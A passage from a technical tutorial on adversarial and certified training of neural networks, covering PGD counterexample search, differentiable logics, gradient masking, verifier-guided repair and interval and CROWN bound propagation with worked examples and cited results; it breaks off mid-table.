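For positive weights, the maximum over the square is twice the larger weight. When both weights are 1, the whole right-hand edge attains it. Suppose training lowers f with a learning rate of 0.05:

- At (1, 0), the gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 1). The weights become 0.95 and 0.95, and the maximum falls from 2 to 1.9.
- At (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 0). The weights become 0.9 and 1, and the maximum is still 2.

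After the second update, (1, −1) is the only maximiser. If the next search finds it, training lowers w₂ to 0.9 as well and the maximum falls to 1.8, the same as after two updates at (1, 0). But a search that starts anywhere in the top quarter of the square leads back to (1, 1), where the output is now only 1.8, so it finds no violation of "f ≤ 1.95" even though the output at (1, −1) is still 2.

An update at a single worst-case point can also raise the worst-case loss by making the network less robust at other points in the region, as Latorre and colleagues showed in work described in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). Their method, Danskin's Descent Direction, combines the gradients from several adversarial points to approximate the direction of steepest descent. In the small network, averaging the gradients at (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives (1, 1), and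 a step using this average lowers the maximum immediately.

The theorem's conditions don't hold exactly in practice, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD may miss the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, but reports that adversarial training still gives good robustness in experiments, at least against the kind of change used in training. The theorem is therefore a reason to use the update, but it doesn't guarantee that the update lowers the worst-case loss.

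### Losses that go flat

PGD cannot leave a point where the gradient is zero. In the small network, both units are off in the triangle x₁ < −|x₂|, which covers a quarter of the square. A search that starts there, for example at (−0.6, 0.2), never moves. A few random restarts usually solve this problem. The other three quarters of starts reach the maximum, so the probability that four starts all fail is (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%.

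The problem is much worse if the search climbs the clipped loss max(f − 1.95, 0) instead of f. This loss is flat wherever the property holds, so about 98.7% of starts have zero gradient, and PGD finds a violation only if the starting point is already one. Finding a violation with 99% probability takes 362 starts, the same number as random sampling, and almost all the gradient steps are wasted.

This affects any differentiable logic whose loss is flat once the property holds. For a single comparison, the rules are:

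| Logic | Loss for t ≤ t′ | Slope when the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| DL2 | max(t − t′, 0) | none |
| Fuzzy logics, as adapted by Flinkow and colleagues | max(t − t′, 0) / (\|t\| + \|t′\|) | none |
| Signal Temporal Logic (STL) | t − t′ | yes |
| Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) | t − t′ | yes |

STL was designed for statements about signals over time. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) sets out its rules beside those of DL2 and the fuzzy logics. For "A and B" with losses a and b, the more recent QLL uses LogSumExp as a smooth maximum, (1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ). Both conditions receive some gradient, and the more violated one receives more. But with p = 5 and both losses at −0.1, the result is about +0.04, which indicates a violation even though both conditions hold. A program should therefore check a suspected counterexample against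 the original condition.

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, measured how much the choice of loss affects the search. They trained small MNIST classifiers with different logics and attacked each network twice with Auto-PGD, once using the loss it was trained with and once using the QLL loss. One property requires the correct class's score to be at least 0.7 for all changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The other requires the correct class to have the highest score for all changes of up to 0.2 per pixel. The table gives the share of test images for which the search found no violation, averaged over five training runs.

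| Property | Training loss | Search with the training loss | Search with the QLL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score at least 0.7 | DL2 | 100% | 62.7% |
| | STL | 100% | 100% |
| | QLL | 100% | 100% |
| Correct score highest | Gödel (fuzzy) | 94.7% | 0.3% |
| | DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% |
| | QLL | 67.7% | 67.8% |

The first property is a single comparison, so DL2 and QLL differ only in the clipping. The search with the clipped loss found no violations in the DL2 network, although the search with the unclipped loss found them on more than a third of the images. Clipping probably also weakened the training, because a search that stays where the loss is flat provides no gradient for updating the weights.

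For the second property, the ranking reverses. The Gödel network looks best under its own search and fails almost completely under the other. This comparison may favour QLL, since the QLL networks were never tested with a search that used a different loss. But a verifier, which uses none of these losses, also proved both properties for more images in the QLL networks than in the DL2 networks. For this property, which joins several comparisons with "and", the logics differ in more than whether the slope is nonzero. Flinkow and colleagues say that their experiments don't separate the effect of the loss's range from that of the smooth maximum.

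The search and the weight update can use different losses. A program can run gradient ascent on f − 1.95 to find the point and then penalise max(f − 1.95, 0) there. This removes the region where the second loss is flat from the search without changing the training objective, because both losses have the same maximisers whenever a violation exists.

### Masked gradients and the collapse of single-step training

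A gradient can also be useless for reasons unrelated to the property loss. Suppose a program rounds both inputs of the small network to two decimal places before evaluating it. The output changes by at most 0.01, but the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting points, even though violations of "f ≤ 1.95" still exist. Researchers call this a masked gradient.

Large scores have a similar effect on cross-entropy. If the correct score leads every other score by 10, the gradient is small, but its sign still gives a usable search direction. Multiplying all the scores by 20 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the lead to 200, and e⁻²⁰⁰ is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed gradient is zero. Dividing the scores by 20 before the search, or maximizing the score differences directly, restores the gradient.

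Adversarial training can produce masked gradients by itself, because the training loss also falls when the search merely stops finding violations.

Training with a single search step is especially prone to this. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient at the original image and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This finds the exact maximum if the loss is linear across the region, and it takes much less compute than a 20-step search. But single-step training can collapse suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under a multi-step attack can quickly drop to nearly zero while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high or even rises.

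A one-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose the loss is 4x(1 − x) between the original input, x = 0, and the edge of the region, x = 1. The loss rises to the right of 0, so a single full step in that direction lands on x = 1, where the loss is zero. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches the maximum loss of 1 at x = 0.5 in five steps. Training that tests only x = 1 does not penalize the high loss in between.

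One counterexample search clearly failed in Flinkow and colleagues' comparison of differentiable logics. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on rules such as "if the score for cat is at least 0.1, then dog must score at least as high as frog". With Gödel logic, 65.08% of random points satisfied the property, compared with 86.08% of the points found by Auto-PGD. If the search were working, its points should satisfy the property no more often than the random points it starts from.

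In this case the loss itself may be the cause. Suppose an input scores 0.05 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.5 for frog. The rule holds because cat is below the threshold of 0.1. But the fuzzy comparison counts "cat is at least 0.1" as 0.67 true and "dog is at least as high as frog" as 0.18 true, so Gödel logic gives the implication a truth value of 0.18. The loss is therefore 0.82 at a point that satisfies the rule, and the search may select this point over a real violation with a lower loss.

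Several inexpensive tests reveal such failures:

| Test result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Random points violate the property more often than searched points | flat or masked gradients, or a loss that disagrees with the property |
| Accuracy is high under one step but near zero under 20 or more | collapse of single-step training |
| Each increase in restarts reveals many more violations | many starts on flat ground or at poor local maxima |
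| A signed or rescaled loss reveals violations that the training loss missed | a clipped or saturated loss |

A network can pass all four tests and still violate the property, since they only compare one incomplete search with another.

### Arbitrary boxes and formulas

Most work on adversarial training concerns cubes around images and a single kind of property. The framework that Flinkow and colleagues published in 2025, which includes the drone controller, combines PGD on arbitrary boxes with a choice of differentiable logics. The user writes a property as "if P(x), then Q(f(x))". P sets constant limits on the input coordinates, and the framework defines "and" as an intersection of boxes, "or" as a union and "not" as a complement. A differentiable logic turns Q into the loss. The software stores a lower and an upper limit for every coordinate with each training example, and a modified Auto-PGD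 searches within these limits.

An intersection of boxes is either a box or empty, but a union or a complement usually isn't a box. A union of a few boxes needs a separate search in each box, and training can then use the worst point found.

For the drone, they trained a separate network for each of four properties. Each search used 80 restarts of 50 steps, or 4,000 gradient evaluations. The table shows how often test points satisfied each property after ordinary training and after training with DL2. The last column gives the root-mean-square prediction error after DL2 training; after ordinary training, the error was 0.00036.

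| Situation and required output | Ordinary, random points | Ordinary, PGD | DL2, random points | DL2, PGD | Error with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: f ≥ 0.187 | 96.88% | 34.38% | 100% | 98.44% | 0.00066 |
| Close to the line at a suitable pitch: 0.184 ≤ f ≤ 0.19 | 23.44% | 0% | 100% | 95.31% | 0.00104 |
| Just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast: f ≤ 0.187 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95.31% | 0.00123 |
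| Close to the line: f changes by at most 0.3 times the change in the input | 57.81% | 0% | 100% | 71.88% | 0.00185 |

After DL2 training, PGD still found violations of all four properties, although random points revealed none. For the last property, a fuzzy logic did better than DL2, with 93.75% satisfaction under PGD, but its prediction error was also higher, at 0.00217. All these percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests they come from 64 test points. If so, 95.31% means three violations, and a difference of three percentage points between logics is only two test points.

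The third property's definition also seems to contain a misprint. As printed, "moving fast" requires the drone's local x-velocity to be at most −0.3 metres per second, but the listed range for that input is 0.97 to 3.49. No state in that range would qualify, so the property would hold trivially. The limit would fit the other velocity, which ranges from −0.61 to −0.04.

On MNIST, Flinkow and colleagues used PGD with 20 steps and 30 restarts to train for the property that limits output changes to 0.05. With DL2, the share of points found by PGD that satisfied the property rose from 0.49% to 92.38%, while prediction accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96%. With a fuzzy logic, the share was similar, at 92.18%, but accuracy fell to 86.27%. All the experiments took just under 27 hours. The framework only searches for violations, and Flinkow and colleagues name certified training as a possible extension.

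Language models raise a further problem because text is discrete, so a gradient step cannot turn one word into a slightly different one. PGD can instead search the embedding space, which represents each word or sentence as a list of numbers. But Flinkow and colleagues point out that a cube around one sentence's embedding may contain no other valid sentence. A violation found there disproves the property for the cube without showing that any real text causes a failure. Sentences with the same meaning may also lie outside the cube, so the search misses them. Boxes with a different width in each coordinate can fit a set of related sentences more closely. The smallest convex region containing the sentences (their convex hull) would fit better still, but finding it takes a lot of computation.

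### Repair with a verifier in the loop

PGD can fail to find a violation that exists. A verifier with enough time either finds one or proves that there is none, so some methods use it to supply the training points. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse a loop of this kind:

1. Choose weights that minimise a cost, such as the prediction loss, while satisfying the property at every counterexample collected so far.
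2. Run the verifier on the resulting network.
3. If it finds a counterexample, add it to the collection and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

The property is a hard constraint at each collected point, not a penalty as in ordinary PGD training, and old points stay in the collection. Step 1 is the same kind of problem as in the scenario theorem, except that a verifier chooses the points instead of random sampling. If the loop stops, the property holds throughout the region, and Boetius and colleagues prove that the weights also minimise the objective, at least locally, subject to the full property.

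But the loop may not stop. Boetius and colleagues give an example with a single weight θ and the output θ − x, which must be at least zero for every x from 0 to 1. The aim is to minimise |θ|, so the best solution is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, a verifier that returns the worst counterexample gives x = 1, and the loop finishes after one correction. A verifier that returns any counterexample might give 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each violates the constraint for the current θ, but θ never passes 1/2, so the loop runs forever.

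Even with the worst counterexample each time, what they could prove depends on the model:

| Model and region | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|
| Output linear in the input, linear property, region bounded by flat faces | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid unit, linear property, box | yes |
| Neural network, bounded region | not known |
| Neural network, unbounded region | no |

In the first two cases, a worst counterexample can always be found at a corner of the region. The region has finitely many corners, so the loop eventually finds no new ones. In a network with several layers, the worst point can lie anywhere in the region and can move after each correction. The question therefore remained open for a neural network on a box, the case that matters most in practice.

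For a linear model with one input, the corners are the two ends of an interval, so no loop is necessary. Boetius and colleagues imposed the property at both ends and solved for the best weights directly. They tested this on 100 small linear models that predict where a record lies in a database. Under the stricter of two error limits, the direct method succeeded for 72%, compared with 58% and 30% for two earlier counterexample-guided methods. Since the direct method finds a solution whenever one exists, no linear model could have met the limit in the other 28% of cases.

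In the neural network experiments, verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample caused no practical trouble, despite the theoretical warning. On MNIST and ACAS Xu networks, using the worst counterexample reduced the number of corrections more often than not, but finding it took so long that stopping at the first one was usually faster overall.

PGD can also speed up the loop by supplying counterexamples until it finds no more, and then the verifier takes over. On the MNIST network, PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier that stopped at the first counterexample, and it could find larger violations. The verifier often found more violations after PGD had stopped finding any, so the network needed several more corrections before the proof succeeded.

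## Computing a sound upper bound

Random sampling and PGD evaluate the network at single inputs, so they can find a violation of a property but can't prove that none exists. Bound propagation passes the whole input region through the network. It replaces each number in the forward pass with a range, or a pair of linear functions, that encloses the true value for every input in the region. The upper end of the final range is a sound upper bound on the output. This bound requires no search and has a gradient with respect to the weights almost everywhere, so training can lower it like any other loss.

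### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron from the limits of the previous layer. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that this simple method could train larger networks than more elaborate methods could.

Describe a box by its centre c and its radius r, which is half its width in each coordinate. An affine layer computes z = Wx + b. Any input in the box is c + d, where each dⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ, so

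zᵢ = (Wc + b)ᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼdⱼ.

The sum is largest when every dⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as Wᵢⱼ, which makes it Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. The smallest value is the negative of this. The layer's output therefore has

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so a neuron with limits l and u has limits ReLU(l) and ReLU(u) afterwards. The same rule covers tanh, sigmoid and other increasing functions. Each affine layer takes two matrix multiplications, one with W and one with |W|, so the bound costs about as much as two forward passes.

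The radius can differ between coordinates, so boxes like the drone's need no special treatment, and there is no step size to choose.

For the small network f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square:

- The square has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1).
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so they run from −2 to 2.
- After the ReLUs, both run from 0 to 2.
- Their sum runs from 0 to 4.

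The upper bound is 4, twice the exact maximum of 2, so it doesn't prove the true property "f ≤ 2.5".

### Linear bounds

An interval gives a neuron's highest value but not the inputs that produce it. Linear relaxation keeps some of this information by bounding each neuron between two linear functions. Affine layers are already linear, and so is a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region, so only a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive needs an approximation.

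Suppose z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. ReLU is convex, so the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) never falls below it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(z), because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, describe how CROWN, a widely used bounding method, combines these lines. To bound an output from above, a program works backwards through the network:

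1. Write the output as a linear function of the last layer of hidden units.
2. Replace each unit with its upper line if its coefficient is positive, and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
3. Substitute the affine layer that produced the inputs of these units, and collect the coefficients. Terms with opposite signs cancel here.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
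5. Set each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative.

In the small network, both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both coefficients are positive, which gives

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the linear bound is tighter than the interval bound. But at 3, it is still too high to prove that f ≤ 2.5.

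The lower slope α matters when a coefficient is negative or when the program computes a lower bound. With α = 0, the lower bound on f is 0, which is exact. With α = 1, it is 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, looser than the interval bound of 0. CROWN sets α = 1 if u > |l| and α = 0 otherwise. A later variant, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) provides a C++ implementation.

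Linear bounds can therefore be looser than interval bounds, and they often are on networks trained with IBP. Zhang and colleagues used IBP to train an MNIST classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Interval bounds proved 89.32% of the test images robust, but CROWN proved only 34.74%.

### Where the slack comes from

Each step of the interval calculation is exact on its own. z₁ reaches 2 at (1, 1), and z₂ reaches 2 at (1, −1). The error enters when the last layer adds the two maxima, because attaining both at once would require x₁ = 2, which is outside the square.

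Interval bounds lose this relation between neurons even when every ReLU is effectively linear. In a smaller box, where x₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.1, both units are always on, so f = 2x₁ and the exact maximum is 1.2. Linear bounds also give 1.2, but interval bounds give 1.4 because they treat z₁ and z₂ separately, and each can reach 0.7.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express the difference in one formula. For a network of purely linear layers with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L and an input radius of ε, the output has

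- exact radius |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε
- interval radius |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε.

The exact calculation multiplies the matrices first, which lets positive and negative terms cancel, and takes absolute values at the end. IBP takes absolute values at every layer, so these terms can't cancel. In the smaller box, the exact radius is 0.2 and the interval radius is 0.4. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of exact to interval radius the tightness, which is 0.5 here. They prove that, for randomly initialised linear networks, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. The two radii are equal when all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign, for example when all weights are non-negative.

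The linear bound is still loose for a similar reason. Each unit's upper line must cover inputs from −2 to 2, the full range the unit takes over the square. At (1, 1), the line for z₁ = 2 is exact, but the line for z₂ = 0 gives 1 instead of 0. The two inputs are not independent, because |z₁| + |z₂| never exceeds 2, and a bound that treats the units together can use this. Since f is convex and equals 2 at the corners where x₁ = 1 and 0 at the corners where x₁ = −1, it is at most 1 + x₁ throughout the square, which gives the exact maximum of 2.

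Some verifiers do use such relations. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) couples groups of ReLUs through quadratic constraints, but each bound then requires solving a semidefinite programme, which takes much more computation than a pass through the network. Splitting the region into smaller boxes also tightens both kinds of bound.

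### Bounds through a formula

A property usually compares outputs with limits or with each other, and may join several comparisons. Bounds have to pass through these operations too.

To check a comparison t ≤ t′ between two outputs, a program should bound the difference t − t′ directly. Suppose the last hidden units h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 2, and the outputs are y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂. Then y₂ ≤ y₁ always holds, because y₂ − y₁ = −2h₂ is never positive. But bounding the outputs separately gives intervals from 0 to 4 for y₁ and from −2 to 2 for y₂, which allow y₂ − y₁ to be as large as 2. Merging the subtraction into the last affine layer avoids this error with almost no extra computation. Gowal and colleagues found that this improved training slightly but consistently, and LeCates and Wu build it into their program by adding the comparison as a final layer.

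In both DL2 and the signed logic, "and" and "or" are monotone, meaning that raising the loss of one part never lowers the loss of the whole. A program can therefore compute a sound upper bound for a formula by replacing each comparison's loss with its upper bound and applying the usual rules for "and" and "or". Negation reverses the direction, so it is simplest to remove it first by rewriting "not (A or B)" as "not A and not B" and reversing the comparisons.

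For "and", the signed rule adds no slack of its own, because the maximum of two losses over the region is the larger of their two maxima. DL2's sum can add slack. If the bounds on the drone's output are 0.182 and 0.192, the two penalties for 0.184 ≤ f ≤ 0.19 can each reach 0.002, so their bounds add up to 0.004, although no output violates both limits. The summed bound is still zero exactly when the program has proved both comparisons.

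Bounding each half of an "or" separately can give a useless upper bound. For x₁ between −1 and 1, the formula "x₁ ≤ 0 or x₁ ≥ 0" is always true, and its signed loss, min(x₁, −x₁), never exceeds zero. But the loss of the first half reaches 1 at x₁ = 1, and the loss of the second half reaches 1 at x₁ = −1. Combining these separate bounds gives min(1, 1) = 1, and DL2's product also gives 1 × 1 = 1. This bound is sound, but even perfect bounds on x₁ would not lower it.

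The cause is that the formula requires at least one half of the "or" to hold at each input, while separate bounds can only prove that the same half holds at every input. For the ACAS Xu property, this means that one particular advisory must score higher than "clear of conflict" throughout the region, although the property allows different advisories to do so at different inputs. An implication has the same problem, because "if A then B" means "not A or B". LeCates and Wu's program also checks the branches of an "or" one by one and succeeds if it can prove any one of them.

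Training on such a bound sends the gradient only through the branch closest to being proved, which pushes that branch to hold across the whole region. The network may be able to achieve this, but it is a stricter requirement than the property itself. One remedy is to split the region, here at x₁ = 0, so that each part can use a different branch. Another is to bound the average of the branches, since the smaller of two numbers is never above their average. The average of x₁ and −x₁ is 0, so bounding it as a single linear function proves the formula. Other weighted averages also give valid upper bounds, and a program can choose the weights that give the lowest one.

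### Training on the bound

The simplest certified loss is the bound itself. For the drone property that requires f ≤ 0.187 (just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast), it is max(U − 0.187, 0), where U is the upper bound on the output. For a classifier, let mᵢ be the lower bound on the correct score minus the score of wrong class i. The certified loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)).

Cross-entropy increases when a wrong score rises relative to the correct one, so this value is at least the worst-case cross-entropy over the region. If it is below log 2, the prediction must be correct throughout the region.

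The small network shows how slack affects training. Let the output weights w₁ and w₂ vary again, starting from 1. As long as both are positive, the interval bound is 2w₁ + 2w₂, and its gradient is (2, 2). With the learning rate of 0.05 from the PGD example, each update lowers both weights by 0.1. A PGD update could change only one weight and leave the other violation in place, but the interval bound always covers both violations. After four updates, the bound has fallen from 4 to 2.4, which proves "f ≤ 2.5".

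The true maximum has fallen from 2 to 1.2, although the network satisfied the property from the start. Training with linear bounds could stop earlier, when both weights are about 0.83 and the true maximum is 1.67. Any slack in the bound therefore further restricts what the network can compute.

Training can also reduce the slack by changing the weights so that fewer terms cancel. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with IBP, and interval bounds proved robustness to changes of up to 0.3 for 91.79% of test images. An exact solver, which takes far more computation, raised this only to 91.95%. The next section discusses why such loose bounds often train better networks than tighter ones.

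At the start of training, however, the intervals are so wide that the certified loss gives little guidance. The usual recipe therefore introduces the bounds gradually:

1. Initialise the weights so that intervals keep roughly the same width from layer to layer.
2. Train briefly on the ordinary loss alone (warm-up).
3. Enlarge the region from a single point to its full size (ramp-up). With a general box, this means multiplying all the radii by a factor that grows from 0 to 1.
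4. During the ramp-up, train on κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (certified loss), and lower κ from 1 to a final value between 0.5 and 0.
5. Continue at full size until training ends.

When the region is a single point, the certified loss equals the ordinary loss at that point, so gradually enlarging the region changes the loss smoothly. Gowal and colleagues found this gradual enlargement necessary and chose a final κ of 0.5. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, lowering κ to 0 usually gave the best balance between ordinary and certified accuracy. Both groups trained their CIFAR-10 networks on regions 10% larger than those used for testing.

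Early versions of the recipe needed thousands of epochs. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced this to two problems.

The first problem is the initial weights. Standard initialisation keeps the neurons' values at a moderate size because positive and negative terms cancel, but interval widths do not cancel. For random weights that are symmetric around zero, Shi and colleagues show that a layer with n inputs multiplies the average width by (n/2) · E|W|, where E|W| is the average absolute weight. Under the common Xavier initialisation this factor is √n/4. With 1,000 inputs per layer it is about 7.9, so six layers widen the intervals about 240,000 times. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n makes the factor exactly 1.

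The second problem is that training with IBP tends to produce dead units, which are ReLUs that are off for every input in the region. A dead unit always outputs 0, an interval of zero width, so switching units off is an easy way to tighten the bounds. But dead units contribute nothing to the prediction and pass back no gradient. Shi and colleagues counter this with batch normalisation in every layer, which shifts the ReLUs' inputs back towards zero.

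They also add two penalties during the ramp-up. One applies when the intervals in a layer become much wider than those at the input. The other applies when always-on and always-off units contribute very unequally to a layer's mean or variance. Both fade to zero as the region reaches full size.

For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, they measured the effect of these changes over 160 epochs:

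| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| With batch normalisation in every layer | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| With the new initialisation as well | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| With both penalties as well | 48.28% | 34.42% |

The new initialisation did not help by itself. It makes the weights small, which also shrinks the outputs and can slow early training. It did help when combined with the penalties.

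According to Kaulen and colleagues, all the leading methods in 2026 still compute their bounds with IBP and include the regularisation from Shi and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues also searched automatically over learning rates, schedules and weights such as κ, and found better settings than the published ones for most methods, so a disappointing result may reflect poor tuning.

### Signs of failure

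If the last layer's weights are all zero, the network's output is constant and its bounds are exact, because every output interval has zero width. Such a classifier gives every class the same score, so its certified loss is the logarithm of the number of classes, or 2.303 for ten. A certified loss that settles near this value suggests that training has collapsed. With a property like "f ≤ 2.5", the collapse is harder to notice. A network that always outputs 0 satisfies the property, so the collapse shows only in the prediction loss.

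A fall in ordinary accuracy is normal in certified training, but its size shows how much the bounds restrict the network. The results that Melis and colleagues report for seven-layer networks allow a comparison between pure IBP training and PGD training:

| Data and largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy, PGD | Ordinary accuracy, IBP | Certified accuracy, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.87% | 98.26% |
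| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 26.77% | 19.82% |

IBP loses less than one percentage point of accuracy on MNIST but 20 or more on the photographs. The PGD networks are more accurate, but a verifier given up to 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images tested in each setting.

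Some failures can be detected inside the network before they affect accuracy. If the average interval width grows by a large factor at each layer, the initialisation or the normalisation is probably the cause. A growing share of units that are inactive throughout the region suggests the imbalance that Shi and colleagues describe. Monitoring both takes little extra computation, since IBP already computes bounds for every neuron.

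Training can also diverge while the region is growing. Zhang and colleagues found that IBP without any ordinary loss did not converge reliably on all the small and medium-sized networks they trained when the ramp-up was short. A longer ramp-up, a larger κ or a tighter bound in the early phase makes this less likely.

### CROWN-IBP and the cost of each bound

The lines in a linear relaxation depend on the limits l and u, so a program must compute these limits for every hidden unit before it can bound the output. Full CROWN computes them with the same backward substitution, treating each hidden unit in turn as an output, which is accurate but slow. CROWN-IBP, the hybrid by Zhang and colleagues, takes the hidden limits from a quick IBP pass and runs the backward substitution only from the outputs.

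With one hidden layer, the two methods give the same result because the interval limits on the first layer are exact. They differ if we add a second layer, g = ReLU(f − 3.5), to the small network. Since f never exceeds 2, g is always 0.

- IBP bounds f by 4, so it bounds g by 0.5.
- CROWN-IBP also takes the input of the new ReLU to lie between −3.5 and 0.5. The upper line is then f/8, and substituting back to the input gives (x₁ + 2)/8, which is at most 0.375.
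- Full CROWN first bounds f by 3. The new unit is therefore always off, and the bound on g is exactly 0.

During training, CROWN-IBP takes a weighted average of its own margin and IBP's, β × (CROWN-IBP margin) + (1 − β) × (IBP margin). Both margins are sound lower bounds, so their weighted average is too. β usually falls from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up, so the tighter CROWN-IBP bound stabilizes early training and the final phase uses only IBP.

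For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout and raised certified accuracy to 53.97%, compared with 44.12% for Gowal and colleagues' IBP network. With changes of up to 8/255 and no ordinary loss, they measured 33.06% for CROWN-IBP and 28.78% for IBP. The advantage depends on the schedule and the implementation. When Shi and colleagues trained for only 160 epochs with batch normalisation in every layer, a faster version of CROWN-IBP reached 30.33% and plain IBP reached 32.99%.

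Zhang and colleagues compare the number of operations for a network with L layers of n units each and K outputs. The last column is for seven layers of 1,000 units and ten outputs, ignoring constant factors.

| Bound | Cost relative to a forward pass | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2 | 2 |
| CROWN-IBP | K | 10 |
| Full CROWN | L · n + K | about 7,000 |

Convolutional networks make full CROWN even less practical, because graphics processors have no efficient operation for multiplying two convolutional layers. CROWN-IBP avoids this by starting from the small final layer. Loss fusion bounds the loss directly instead of each margin, which removes CROWN-IBP's dependence on K.

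Measured training times differ less than the table suggests, partly because every method also has to update the weights. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues report 30.0 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 54.8 for IBP and 78.5 for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, on one graphics card. Their full training run took 2.6 hours. An earlier CROWN-IBP run of 2,000 epochs needed about 20 times as much computation.

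IBP can also be faster than searching for counterexamples. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP, 8.5 for seven-step PGD and about 120 for an earlier method based on linear relaxation. For a controller as small as the drone's, with 96 hidden units, even full CROWN should be practical.

### How large the networks are

Certified training is still done at a much smaller scale than ordinary deep learning. The largest inputs in the 2026 work are colour photographs from ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers each. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* trains a seven-layer convolutional network to sort them into 1,000 classes. The network reaches 28.62% ordinary accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. The paper omits this data set when testing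 other variants of the method because those tests would take too much computation. Melis and colleagues also use a seven-layer network, and their largest data set is TinyImageNet.

The inputs and networks have not grown much since 2018. Gowal and colleagues had already used IBP on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, with a network of 8 million weights and 1.8 million hidden units. It reached 15.96% ordinary and 6.13% certified accuracy, compared with 0.1% for a constant classifier. The newer result is more than twice as good, but it mixes IBP with counterexamples from PGD and uses a slower, more powerful verifier after training, so better bounds do not explain the gain.

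The range of architectures has grown more than their size. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) applies IBP training to recurrent text models such as Mamba, which read a document one step at a time, to make them robust to synonym substitutions. Training follows a familiar schedule of 8,000 steps. The first 2,000 use only the ordinary loss, and a gradual ramp-up follows, with a final κ of 0.5. Four variants, trained on 22,500 documents, reached mean accuracies between 83.6% and 86.6% on unchanged text.

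## Choosing between interval and linear bounds

For large regions, training on linear bounds usually gives lower certified accuracy than training on interval bounds, even though linear bounds are much tighter on an ordinarily trained network. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained a small convolutional MNIST classifier with five different bounds, for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They used each bound both to train a network and to certify it. Besides IBP and CROWN, they tested:

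- hBox, which tracks linear relations exactly until it meets a ReLU that can switch, and uses an interval for that unit
- DeepZ, which has the same upper line as CROWN but a parallel lower line, with slope u/(u − l)
- CROWN-IBP with β fixed at 1, so that training never moves to pure interval bounds.

The tightness of each bound was measured on an ordinarily trained network as the area under a curve showing the share of images the bound could certify at each radius.

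| Bound | Tightness on an ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training |
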